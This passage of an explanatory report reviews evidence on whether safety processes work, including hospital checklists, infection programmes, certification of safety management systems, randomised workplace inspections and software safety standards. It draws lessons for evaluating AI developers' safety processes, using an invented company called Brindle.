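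A central line is a tube that doctors place in a large vein to give drugs or monitor a patient, and bacteria can enter the blood through it. The Michigan Keystone project promoted five practices to prevent this, including washing hands, disinfecting the skin with chlorhexidine and removing lines that patients no longer need. Staff also received a checklist of the practices, regular coaching and figures on their infection rates. According to *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement*, the 103 intensive care units that took part had 85 per cent of the state's intensive-care beds.

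Infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter days (days on which a patient had a line in place). Keystone had no control group, but *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites later research suggesting that the effect was probably real. In a randomised trial elsewhere, hospitals that used the programme improved faster than the background trend.

England then tried to repeat the success with Matching Michigan, a programme that ran from 2009 to 2011 in more than 200 intensive care units. The first adult units to join started with 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter days, and by the end the rate across all adult units was 1.48, a fall of 60 per cent. Someone comparing only the rates before and after would have attributed the whole fall to the programme.

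The units joined in four successive groups, so researchers could compare those that had joined with those still waiting. Infections fell as fast in the waiting units as in those that had joined. Each new group started at about the infection rate that the previous group had reached after joining. Infections that patients had caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell at the same pace. The programme's effect was therefore hard to detect. It may still have had some effect, because waiting units had heard about the programme and could have copied it.

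### Why the English programme added so little

Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 English units, 17 of them in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff. Staff in one unit said the programme had transformed their work. In five units it had strengthened existing efforts, and in 11 it had changed little. These categories are based on what staff believed had influenced them, not on measured infection rates, but the observations may explain why the effect was small.

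English units had already started to improve. The health department had promoted the same infection-control practices since 2007, and the two observed units outside the programme used them too. Many staff thought they had already solved the problem, and in one unit someone crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan".

The two programmes also worked differently. Michigan units met every six months and came to see themselves as part of a shared effort. English units attended two training events, had little further contact and often saw the programme as another order from the government. Some units dismissed high infection counts as bad data, while others took low counts as proof that they did not need to change.

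Everyone in the transformed unit was surprised when the data showed a high infection rate. A senior doctor then had nurses watch each insertion and interrupt if they saw a mistake, even when he or another senior doctor was inserting the line. Infections fell to zero. The package could evidently make a large difference in a unit that had an infection problem, staff who believed the figures and a respected leader, but few of the observed units met all three conditions.

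The infection counts were uncertain. The Health Foundation's *Lining Up* (2013) concluded that units collected and interpreted data too inconsistently for fair comparisons between organisations. In a check of 17 units, the number of blood samples each unit sent for testing ranged from about 5 to 40 per 100 patient days. A unit that tests fewer patients will find fewer infections, even if its patients are no safer.

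### Better practice without fewer deaths

A checklist might fail to save lives because staff don't follow it. The BetterBirth trial tested a WHO childbirth checklist in Uttar Pradesh, India, and directly measured what birth attendants did. *Outcomes of a Coaching-Based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist Program in India* (Semrau et al., 2017) reports that researchers matched 120 health facilities in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to receive the checklist and eight months of coaching.

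Independent observers watched births at some of the facilities. Two months after coaching began, attendants carried out 73 per cent of a set of essential practices at the coached facilities and 42 per cent at the others. At 12 months, after coaching had ended, the figures were 62 per cent and 44 per cent. But among more than 157,000 births, the baby died, or the mother died or had a severe complication, in 15.1 per cent of births at the coached facilities and 15.3 per cent at the others (relative risk 0.99, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.83 to 1.18).

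As in Ontario, the interval includes a modest benefit. But the trial shows that practice can improve greatly without a comparable improvement in outcomes. The practices that improved may not have been the ones that mattered most, or the facilities may have lacked the skills and equipment to save mothers and babies once something had gone wrong. Attendants may also have been more careful when observers were present, in which case practice improved less at other births than at the observed ones.

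### Why the results differ

Staff can fill in a checklist without doing the checks. Dixon-Woods and colleagues observed 17 participating units. Staff in only eight understood that they should use the checklist while inserting a line rather than fill it in afterwards, and only two units always used it that way.

A process that people carry out only some of the time has a diluted effect:

overall reduction = share of cases with genuine checks × reduction in those cases.

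If surgical teams in Ontario did genuine checks in 40 per cent of operations, and the checks reduced deaths in those operations by a quarter, deaths overall would fall by 10 per cent. This is close to the 9 per cent that Urbach and colleagues estimated. Nobody knows how often teams in Ontario did genuine checks, so the calculation shows only that poor compliance could account for the small effect.

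**Self-reported compliance.** Ontario's official figures, if accurate, rule out this explanation. After June 2010, hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations. But they knew that the province would publish the figures, and an operating-room nurse often judged whether the team had completed the list. Urbach and colleagues contrast these figures with those from a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39 per cent of operations after it became mandatory. This doesn't prove that Ontario's figures were wrong, but de Jager and colleagues also warn that administrative records may show higher compliance than observers find.

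Studying only the patients whose teams completed the checklist can make it look more effective than it is. A team may skip the list because a patient is bleeding heavily, and that patient is more likely to die anyway. In the Dutch hospital, deaths fell only among patients with completed checklists, and Urbach and colleagues think such selection probably explains much of the difference.

**Low baseline risk.** Hospitals that already do most of the checks have less to gain. De Jager and colleagues found significantly fewer deaths in three of four studies in developing countries, but in none of 13 in developed countries. A benefit is also harder to detect where few patients die. Low risk does not fully explain the Ontario result, however, because the death rate among emergency patients, who faced a much higher risk, fell from 4.51 to 4.12 per cent, about the same proportional fall as for all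 patients.

**Teamwork training.** Many hospitals trained their teams when they introduced the checklist, so some of the improvement may have come from the training. At one American hospital, Bliss and colleagues reported adverse events in 23.6 per cent of earlier operations, 15.9 per cent after team training alone and 8.2 per cent after training with the checklist. On these figures, training accounted for half of the improvement. But teams used the checklist in only 73 operations, so the last figure represents six patients. Training does not reliably reduce complications. In a British study by Morgan and colleagues, complications rose from 21.5 to 26.8 per cent after training and coaching, while they fell slightly in a comparison group. The groups had different kinds of surgery, and the researchers did not adjust for differences between patients.

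One possible explanation is that outcomes were already improving, and Matching Michigan provides the clearest evidence for it. Qaiser and colleagues describe a study in Auckland in which surgical patients' outcomes improved from 2004 to 2013, both before and after the hospital adopted the checklist. Such a trend could explain the large early benefits but not the weak result in Ontario.

A trend can also hide a benefit. *Clinical Efficacy of Combined Surgical Patient Safety System* (Storesund, Haugen and colleagues, 2020) tested added checklists for the periods before and after surgery in three departments of a Norwegian hospital. The complication rate rose from 14.7 to 16.5 per cent. But complications were also rising in surgical units without the new checklists, and neurosurgery's share of the operations studied had grown from 16 to 37 per cent. After adjusting for time, type of surgery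 and patients' health, the odds of a complication were 27 per cent lower with the new checklists. The departments did not adopt the checklists in random order, so whether they appear harmful or helpful depends on the adjustment.

### Lessons for testing other safety processes

The hospital studies suggest that when Brindle, the invented company with the AI agent, tests its hazard review, it should have an outsider attend a random sample of reviews instead of relying on completed forms. If accidents didn't fall, Brindle would then know whether staff had neglected the review or had carried it out properly without benefit. More coaching might fix neglect, but an ineffective review would need to be replaced. The main analysis should still include every team assigned to the review, because teams that skip it may be the ones with the most dangerous releases.

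Brindle could also track accidents that the review cannot affect, as the English researchers did with infections from outside intensive care. For example, clients' employees sometimes pay fraudulent invoices without using the agent. If losses from those payments fell as fast as the agent's losses, the likely cause would be something that affected both, such as a police operation against a fraud ring.

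The best time to run a trial is before everyone adopts the process. Britain's health service began its national checklist programme within weeks of the 2009 study. González Mariño now considers randomised trials inadvisable because so many countries use the checklist.

A regulator that required hazard reviews would have to distinguish the effect of the reviews from the effect of requiring them. Suppose a genuine review halves a company's accident rate, and 80 per cent of companies already hold one. If all the companies are the same size and would be equally dangerous without reviews, a rule that gets the remaining 20 per cent to hold genuine reviews would reduce total accidents by only about 17 per cent. If most of those companies were about to start reviews anyway, the rule would achieve even less, although the reviews would be just as effective.

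## What studies of safety management systems and inspections found

A safety management system covers everything an organisation does about safety, from the policy its directors sign to the guards on its machines. An AI developer's safety process, with its published framework, evaluations and board decisions, is more like such a system than a surgical checklist, which covers one operation. Researchers can study management systems in thousands of ordinary workplaces, where injuries are common enough to count.

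### What a safety management system is

*The Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems* (Robson, Clarke and colleagues, 2005) defines a safety management system as a set of organisational elements in a continuous cycle of planning, implementation, evaluation and improvement, aimed at reducing hazards at work. For example, the directors of a furniture factory might start with a policy that makes one manager responsible for safety. Staff then look for hazards and notice that workers reach past a moving saw blade to clear offcuts. Engineers fit a guard, and supervisors train the operators. Six months later, an auditor checks whether the guard is still there or operators have been taking it off to save time. The directors review the audit and the injury figures, and perhaps buy a different saw.

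Governments used to rely mainly on detailed rules and inspectors who checked compliance. Thomas (2012), in *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems*, written for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, traces the move away from this approach to Britain's Robens Committee, which recommended in the 1970s that companies take responsibility for managing their own risks. Disasters such as the 1976 release of dioxins at Seveso in Italy led to similar requirements elsewhere. Companies asked regulators what they had to do to comply, and regulators gathered whatever looked like good practice into what Thomas calls "an arbitrary collection of activities".

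AI regulation has taken a similar course. California's SB 53, for example, leaves companies to design their own safety practices. Regulators and anyone else evaluating such a company have to judge whether its whole way of finding and controlling hazards works, not just check for a specific safeguard such as a guard on a saw.

### What the reviews concluded

Robson and colleagues searched seven databases and found 4,807 studies. Only 18 were relevant, and nine of those were of at least moderate quality. All nine had favourable results. Some found fewer injuries that kept people off work, and in others employers' insurance premiums for workplace injuries fell by 23 and 52 per cent.

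Despite the nine-out-of-nine result, Robson and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to recommend management systems or to advise against them. Four of the studies looked at voluntary systems, and three of those covered a single workplace. The study designs were simple, and the reviewers suspected that unfavourable results had gone unpublished.

Thomas found 37 relevant studies, of which 19 used objective measures such as accidents or observed behaviour. Several of these found significantly lower accident rates in organisations with a certified safety management system, one that an outside body had checked against a standard. Their findings differed on which components mattered most. The other 18 studies relied on staff's views of how safe their organisation was. In those, management commitment and communication about safety often seemed important.

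Thomas concluded that safety management systems appear to reduce accidents. The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, because organisations that were already safer may be more likely to seek certification. Only 14 of the 37 studies concerned systems meant to prevent rare catastrophes, and a low rate of everyday injuries is a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe.

The research has not improved much since. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025) covers 53 reviews published since 2015. Twelve dealt with education and training, but only two with organisation and management. The underlying studies were often poor, and some tested what workers knew about safety without checking whether fewer of them got hurt.

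### Does certification make firms safer?

A safety certificate open only to workplaces with few injuries will almost certainly look effective, even if the methods it promotes do nothing. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) runs a recognition scheme open only to workplaces with injury rates below their industry's average. In testimony to Congress titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) imagines 100 firms with average injury rates that adopt the scheme's methods, which in his example have no effect. Two years later, some firms have fewer injuries by chance and others have more, and only those with fewer can join. The scheme's members then have below-average injury rates, and their rates have fallen since they adopted the methods. An AI safety certificate open only to companies with few recorded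 incidents would have the same flaw.

OHSAS 18001, a widely used standard for safety management systems, avoids this problem because it requires procedures, not results. But firms still choose whether to apply. Certified workplaces might have fewer injuries because safer workplaces seek certification (a selection effect) or because certification makes workplaces safer (a treatment effect). Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) aimed to separate these effects in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*.

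They combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. For each certified workplace, they looked for uncertified ones with a similar propensity score, which is the estimated probability that a workplace with given characteristics would seek certification. They then compared how injuries changed in the two groups. Invented figures show why both steps are useful:

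| Injuries per 1,000 workers | Before certification | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified workplaces | 80 | 48 | −40% |
| Similar uncertified workplaces | 100 | 75 | −25% |

If injuries at the certified workplaces would have fallen by a quarter without certification, as they did elsewhere, certification prevented 20 per cent of them. Those workplaces would have had 60 injuries per 1,000 workers, and they had 48. Comparing the two groups using only the "after" column gives 36 per cent, which is too high because the certified workplaces were already 20 per cent safer at the start. Looking only at the change in the certified workplaces gives 40 per cent, which is too high because injuries were falling elsewhere too.

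Viswanathan and colleagues found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, and that certification then reduced the total by an estimated 20 per cent. Cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties fell by 24 per cent. According to BSI's *Prioritizing people*, the study covered roughly 300 certified workplaces. Other changes made at the same time could explain some of the fall, for example if a new factory manager applied for the certificate and also replaced the most dangerous machines.

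A larger Danish study found only the first effect. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that obtained certificates with 12,297 similar ones that did not. The certified workplaces had a 14 per cent lower risk of severe accidents two years before certification and a 15 per cent lower risk three years after it. Either safer workplaces had chosen certification, or the workplaces had made their improvements while preparing for it. In the second case, the standard did prevent accidents, but the study could not detect this because the improvements came before its comparison began, two years before certification.

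The Danish figures are also less precise than they look. If we treat the two gaps as independent estimates, their confidence intervals are compatible with a change in the adopters' relative risk anywhere between a fall of about 18 per cent and a rise of about the same size. The study is therefore hard to reconcile with the American estimate of 20 per cent, but it is compatible with a benefit of 5 or 10 per cent.

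The most recent study, *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod, 2026), followed 1,680 firms that joined a scheme in Ontario shortly before or during the COVID-19 pandemic. The scheme gave firms a rebate on their insurance premiums as they completed each stage. Participating firms had no clear reduction in injuries and illnesses that kept people off work, compared with matched firms outside the scheme. When the researchers excluded COVID-19 cases, which the scheme was not designed to prevent, they found reductions of 9 per cent among the first firms to join and 11 per cent among those that joined the following year.

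Sivaraj and colleagues acknowledge that firms that volunteer may have better management and more money to spend on safety. They also suggest that firms may have learned to handle claims differently. For example, if a warehouse worker hurts his back and his employer gives him a desk job for a week, he loses no work time, so his injury isn't counted even though it is just as serious. The paper also lists the Danish study as evidence of a 15 per cent reduction, although nearly all of that gap existed two years before certification.

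By 2021, more than 370,000 workplaces held certificates for ISO 45001, a newer standard based on OHSAS 18001. *The consequences of ISO 45001* (Joo and Baek, 2023) compared 652 certified Korean factories with 652 uncertified ones, matched on size and other characteristics. Safety representatives at the certified factories gave higher scores for management leadership (4.36 out of 5, against 4.18) and for workers' participation in safety. The two groups did not differ significantly in injuries or deaths.

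Joo and Baek suggest that factories may use the certificate more as a symbol of safety than as a way to achieve it, but their figures don't establish this. The certified factories averaged 0.24 injuries each and the others 0.33, a difference of 27 per cent, but there were so few injuries that the difference could be due to chance. The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether either group was improving.

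Together, these studies provide good evidence that certified workplaces are safer on average, which is useful to a customer choosing a supplier. They provide weaker evidence that certification makes workplaces safer. Most of the results are consistent with an effect of around 10 per cent, but also with a smaller one.

### Inspections assigned by lottery

Inspections are easier to study than management systems because the regulator, not the firm, decides which workplaces get one. But regulators often inspect workplaces that have just had an accident, so inspected workplaces tend to have high injury rates, which then fall even without an inspection. Researchers could avoid this problem in California because the state's regulator, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection from 1996 to 2006.

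Levine based his testimony on a 2012 *Science* paper, in which he, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 randomly inspected firms with 409 similar ones. They measured injuries by workers' compensation claims, since an inspection gives nobody a new reason to file one. They avoided the injury logs that firms keep for the regulator, because inspectors often find these incomplete and order firms to record more. In the late 1980s, after OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. An evaluator who relied on the logs could have concluded that inspections cause injuries.

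Injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the comparison firms, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.1 to 17.7 per cent. The cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The improvement seemed to last for at least five years, and there was no sign that inspections led to job losses or drove firms out of business.

However, the comparison was not fully random. The U.S. Department of Labor, in an appraisal with the same title as the study, notes that the researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its firms, so they compared the inspected firms with uninspected ones of the same type, in the same industry and region. Some of these may have been firms that Cal/OSHA had selected but its inspectors had decided not to visit. Injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which is reassuring, but the department rated the causal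 evidence as "moderate".

The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that chose workplaces for inspection by lottery and kept complete records of which were drawn and which were not. The study, summarised by its funder, Arnold Ventures, in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, covered 13,251 unusually dangerous workplaces. Those drawn for inspection had 3 per cent fewer serious injuries than those not drawn over the year of the draw and the next three years. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

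This 3 per cent is the effect of being chosen, but inspectors visited only about 80 per cent of the chosen workplaces. If being chosen had no effect on the workplaces they didn't visit, the effect of an actual inspection was 3 ÷ 0.8, or about 4 per cent. This is probably too low, because over the next three years inspectors also visited 24 per cent of the workplaces that had lost the lottery. The lottery therefore raised the share inspected by only 56 percentage points. Dividing by 0.56 gives about 5 per cent, although this ignores the timing of the visits.

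*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), the published version, reports a larger reduction of 9 per cent, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, compared with 0.8 in the original summary. Each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so the agency spent between about $1,400 and $4,300 per serious injury prevented, not counting what firms spent on repairs. Johnson and colleagues also estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where inspections were likely to help most.

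Even a randomised trial can be too imprecise to detect a realistic effect. Peto, Hoesly and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program*, randomly assigned 2,520 worksites to receive a warning letter, a letter and an inspection, or neither. They found no significant effect. But even with a second, non-randomised analysis, they could rule out only that inspections had reduced the injury rate by more than 40 per cent, when earlier research had led them to expect a reduction of about 3 per cent.

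Peto and colleagues designed their evaluation to include any deterrent effect on the worksites assigned to a letter or an inspection. But none of these studies measures how much the general possibility of an inspection deters carelessness across all worksites. If that possibility makes every factory owner more careful, injuries fall in both groups being compared, and the comparison misses that benefit.

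A regulator with too few auditors to visit every business that uses AI agents could also choose which ones to audit by lottery and keep the list. Detecting an effect of 5 or 10 per cent would require thousands of businesses, so the method would not work for the handful of companies that train the largest models. The regulator would also need accident counts compiled by someone other than the audited businesses. For payments made by the agent from Brindle, the invented company, it might be able to use banks' fraud reports.

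### Which measures prevent the most injuries

Evaluations of a whole management system seldom show which part of it helped. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) instead reviewed 100 studies of particular kinds of measure, 16 of them randomised trials. Engineering controls, which change equipment or surroundings, reduced injuries more than other approaches and worked best when nobody had to decide to use them. Unlike gloves, which workers have to put on, a press that can't close while a hand is inside protects a tired worker as well as an alert one.

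Programmes to improve the safety climate, for example by training managers to talk to staff about safety, had more modest effects, and the follow-up was short. Enforcing rules had fairly consistent but small effects, in line with the inspection trials. Training did little unless employers combined it with other measures. These results come from different industries and kinds of study, so the ranking is less certain than if researchers had compared the measures directly in similar workplaces.

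The findings also change how to interpret the surveys in Thomas's review. Staff whose managers talk about safety a lot may well feel safer, but a change to the machinery is likely to prevent more injuries. Nobody has tested whether the same holds for AI agents, but if it does, Brindle would gain more from software that blocks payments to unverified accounts than from a payment fraud course for its engineers.

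### Safety work and accountability

A company can have a complete management system and still change very little about the work itself. Rae and Provan help explain how by distinguishing safety activities ("safety work") from the prevention of injury ("the safety of work"). They argue that safety work is primarily a performance, although it may also prevent injuries. *Smoke Screen Safety*, a critical blog post, lists the four kinds of safety work they describe. At Brindle, a speech by the chief executive about putting safety first would be social safety work, a report that reassures customers would be demonstrated safety work, and a rule that two managers must sign each hazard review would be administrative. Blocking payments to unverified accounts would be physical safety work, or the nearest thing to it in software, because it changes what the agent can do.

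Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrated on the first three kinds. These professionals struggled to get physical changes made and often could not say what their tasks were meant to achieve. When their advice conflicted with line managers' aims, the managers usually won. If this is typical, the people who run safety management systems spend little time on the measures that prevent the most injuries.

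Some evidence suggests that certified companies do more than produce paperwork. In a survey of 4,202 Danish workplaces, Uhrenholdt Madsen, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2022) found that those with certified systems reported more practical safety measures as well as more procedures. But the workplaces described their own efforts, and the Danish accident study found no further fall in accidents after certification.

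Paperwork can also be useful even if it prevents no accidents directly. Rae and Provan accept that without safety work, organisations could not satisfy outsiders or stay in business. Management systems were meant to provide accountability from the start, because governments that had handed responsibility to companies needed a way to check that companies were taking it. If Brindle's hazard review records that a manager knew the agent could pay unverified accounts and released it anyway, then after a fraud a client or a court can find out who made that decision and why. Managers may also make better decisions when they expect to have to explain them.

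Records have this effect only if people write them at the time and someone with power over the company reads them. Documents written late, like those Fusani and Lami described, could mislead a court as easily as inform it.

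## Whether software safety standards make software safer

Companies that write software for aircraft, cars and industrial plant also follow safety standards, and outsiders check that they comply. But certified flight software causes very few accidents, so researchers can't judge the standards by counting injuries, as they do in factories, and have had to look for other evidence that the standards help.

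### What the standards require

DO-178C covers aircraft software, ISO 26262 covers cars, and IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant. All three set stricter requirements for functions whose failure would be more dangerous. DO-178C has five levels, from Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, for software whose failure would not affect the flight.

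An aircraft might have a program that sounds an alarm when it is close to the ground with its wheels up. Under DO-178C, developers write high-level requirements for the program, turn these into detailed requirements and a design, write the code and load it onto the aircraft's hardware. They check the result of each step against the step before. At Level A, their tests must also achieve modified condition/decision coverage, which means they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the alarm, they need one pair of tests that differ only in height and another pair that differ only in wheel position, with the alarm sounding in just one test of each pair.

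Graydon and Holloway point out that DO-178C contains no direct measure of how much software contributes to safety, or even of whether it is correct. *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards* (Fenton and Neil, 1998) compares a British standard for pushchairs with one for military software. All 28 pushchair requirements concern the finished product, and 11 of them cover properties, such as safety, that depend on how people use it. Of the 115 software requirements, 88 concern the development process, and none covers a property of the finished software in use.

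Fenton and Neil explain that the safety of a program depends on the machine that runs it and the people who use it, so nobody can measure it directly until the program is in service. Assessors have to decide before then, so they look at how the developers worked. For example, the draft of IEC 61508 that Fenton and Neil examined strongly recommended that a separate organisation validate the software at the highest safety level, while an independent person was enough at the lowest. The draft gave no guidance on how much this independence would reduce the probability of failure.

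### The argument from aviation's record

The best-known argument that such standards work comes from aviation. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, which covers the version before DO-178C, Daniels (2014) noted that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner carrying passengers to software failure. He also quoted the computer scientist John Rushby, who thought the standard seemed effective, probably because its rules came from experience and people followed them diligently.

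The record looks worse after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software was doing what its designers had specified. Daniels had already noticed that software worked as specified in most computer-related airline incidents, including one in which a Lufthansa jet ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw. Aviation's record therefore supports the narrower claim that software written under the standard rarely causes accidents by departing from its specification.

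Even this claim doesn't show that the standard made the software safer. Graydon and Holloway object that careful developers could account for both the conformance and the safety. Rushby partly agrees, since he thought the industry's safety culture, experience and conservatism might also have helped. Pilots also help prevent accidents. When a unit supplying flight data failed on a Boeing 777, causing an upset in flight, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally.

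Graydon and Holloway add that nobody has measured the correlation between conformance and safety. Measuring it is difficult because many systems haven't run long enough to reveal how often very rare failures occur, developers have used several versions of the standards, and some assessors are reportedly lenient. There is also no obvious comparison group, because airlines don't carry passengers on jets with uncertified flight software. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) quotes a critic who calls belief in the effectiveness of DO-178C "superstition, not science or engineering".

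Daniels thinks the standard works, but he worries that nobody knows why. Companies that want to save money argue for dropping some of its requirements, and they could unknowingly drop one that prevents accidents.

### Four ways to assess a standard

Graydon and Holloway organised the 2014 workshop, held in Newcastle upon Tyne, to find better evidence. They describe four strategies for assessing a standard.

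One way to test a standard is to measure its effect directly, for example by comparing how many dangerous defects people find after release in software built to different standards. Researchers can do this without knowing how a standard works, but confounders can mislead them, and accidents are usually too rare to compare. Developers also aim for extremely low failure rates, which is another of McDermid's reasons for thinking that accidents can't feasibly test a standard. A target of one dangerous failure per billion hours means one in about 114,000 years of operation.

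Daniels doubted that companies would release historical defect data, or even that they had it. He proposed taking existing open-source software, having one team verify it to Level D and another to Level C, then B, then A, and comparing the defects found with the effort spent. This would show what the extra checks catch, but not whether the standard leads developers to make fewer mistakes, because they would have written the software without following the standard.

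Researchers can also assess the parts of a standard separately. They could plant defects in a program, ask engineers to inspect the code, and count how many defects the engineers find. An experiment like this can establish cause and effect, but the effect of the whole standard may differ from the sum of the effects of its parts. If inspections and tests each find half of all defects, together they find three-quarters when they work independently, but only half when they catch the same defects.

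A third strategy is to test conditions that must hold for the standard to work. For example, assessors need to agree on what counts as compliance, which researchers could check by giving several assessors the same documents. Fusani and Lami report that evaluators each interpret conformance in their own way. In *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence* (2014), Holloway and Johnson proposed testing whether regulators can judge a safety argument that doesn't rely on compliance with existing standards. They suspected that regulators could not, but doubted they could recruit enough of them to find out. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini proposed an experiment to test a theory for predicting failure-free operation from confidence that software has no faults.

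Similar tests are possible for AI. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes planting an error in a safety case and asking the person deciding on deployment to find it. Safety cases can also contain many unintentional errors. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case found poorly defined terms, an incomplete main claim and unresolved objections.

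Testing whether a standard meets the conditions necessary for it to work can reveal a problem, but it can't show that the standard works, because the standard may fail another condition that nobody tested. A failed test can also be hard to interpret. Wiels (2014), in *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards*, notes that people have found bugs in certified software, so certification doesn't guarantee correctness, but she could not tell whether the standard lacked a necessary check or the developers had carried out the checks badly.

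Finally, researchers can check whether a standard solved past problems. Suppose several control systems respond too slowly, and the next version of the standard includes a rule to prevent this. If later systems miss fewer deadlines, the rule may have worked. But it may also have caused new problems elsewhere, and if the committee wrote it after an unusually bad year, regression to the mean could explain the improvement. *Identifying Effective Improvements to Software Safety Practice* (Osborne, 2024) adds that people often evaluate a proposed fix only by asking whether it could have prevented some notable accident, a test that almost any fix designed with that accident in mind will pass.

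### Errors in certified military software

Researchers had an unusual chance to look for errors in certified software when Britain's Ministry of Defence wanted extra checks on the C-130J Hercules, a Lockheed transport aircraft it was buying. According to Praxis Critical Systems' *SPARK*, after certification the company Aerosystems International examined all of the aircraft's software using static analysis, which means inspecting code without running it.

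*Correctness By Construction* (Amey, 2002) reports that the analysts found significant, potentially safety-critical errors in Level A code. It also describes an error from the aircraft's development that shows why testing can miss such errors. A function decided whether to ring a cockpit bell, but for one type of alert the programmer had forgotten to set the answer. The computer used whatever value was in its memory, which usually happened to mean "ring", the correct answer. Engineers had tested for a week without diagnosing the error. Static analysis found it in 20 minutes, because it can detect that a value was never set even when the program gives the right answer.

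The analysts found no statistically significant difference in errors between Level A and Level B code. This is relevant to McDermid's question of whether stricter levels of a standard do more good, because Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage and Level B does not. German (2003), in *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned*, also found no difference in his review of British military avionics. He concluded that developers need static analysis as well as testing, since even the most extensive testing leaves errors that static analysis can find.

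These results don't show that the extra work at Level A is useless. According to German, only about 1 per cent of the anomalies had safety implications. Suppose some Level B code has 1,000 anomalies, ten of them dangerous, and the Level A rules would halve the dangerous ones without affecting the rest. The total would fall only to 995, and a comparison of totals would almost certainly miss the difference. Developers also use Level A for the most critical functions, which may be harder to program. And because all the code met one level or another, the comparison can't show the effect of having a standard at all.

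The choice of programming language seemed to matter much more. According to Amey, code in Ada had a tenth as many errors as code in C, and code in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for static analysis, had a tenth as many as ordinary Ada, which makes a 100-fold difference between C and SPARK. German's figures for a wider range of systems suggest a smaller gap. He gives averages of 26 to 167 anomalies per thousand lines for C, 25 for Ada and 4 for SPARK, so C had between 6 and 42 times as many as SPARK.

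Some of the gap may have other causes. The subcontractors who wrote parts of the C-130J's software used different methods as well as different languages. The SPARK code had also been through static analysis during development, which left fewer errors for later static analysis to find. Amey worked for Praxis, which sold SPARK, although another company did the C-130J analysis.

### Memory errors in Android

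Android, Google's operating system for phones, provides much better evidence on the effect of a programming language. Programs written in C or C++ can read or overwrite parts of memory they shouldn't, and attackers can use such errors to take over a phone. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects most code that could cause these errors. Google has been writing a growing share of Android's new code in Rust while leaving much of the old code in place.

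Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google's figures show that their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76 per cent to 24 per cent over the same period, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it dropped below 20 per cent in 2025. A general improvement in Google's security could also have reduced memory errors, but it should have reduced other vulnerabilities too, much as infections from outside intensive care fell along with the targeted ones in English hospitals.

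Android contains both Rust and C/C++ code, so Vander Stoep could also compare them directly. Engineers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, and they fixed it before release. Google's historical rate for C and C++ is about 1,000 vulnerabilities per million lines, which would mean about 5,000 in the same amount of code. One vulnerability is too few to give a precise rate for Rust, but even the top of the 95 per cent confidence interval, about 5.6 vulnerabilities, gives a rate roughly 900 times lower than for C and C++.

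Knowing how Rust prevents these errors makes it easier to believe that Rust is the cause, and suggests where to look for exceptions. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code is in "unsafe" blocks, where programmers can do things the compiler can't fully check. If those 200,000 lines were as error-prone as C, they would have had about 200 vulnerabilities. But Bae (2026) reports in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* that Microsoft researchers using AI tools found memory errors in Rust's own standard libraries, some of which ordinary "safe" code could trigger.

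The comparison has weaknesses. People have had longer to find errors in the C and C++ code, Google was reporting on its own decision, and programmers weren't assigned a language at random. Many of them write both, though, which makes it less likely that Rust attracted the more careful ones. These problems would have to be very large to explain the result. For Rust to be only ten times safer than C and C++, its 5 million lines would need to contain about 500 vulnerabilities, nearly all of them undiscovered.

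Smaller differences would be much harder to interpret, because the number of vulnerabilities found depends on how hard people look and when companies publish. Google's monthly updates fixed 25 Android vulnerabilities in October 2026 (Arghire, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*, 2026) and 216 in November (The Hacker News, *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE*, 2026). This increase can't mean that Android's code became nearly nine times worse in a month.

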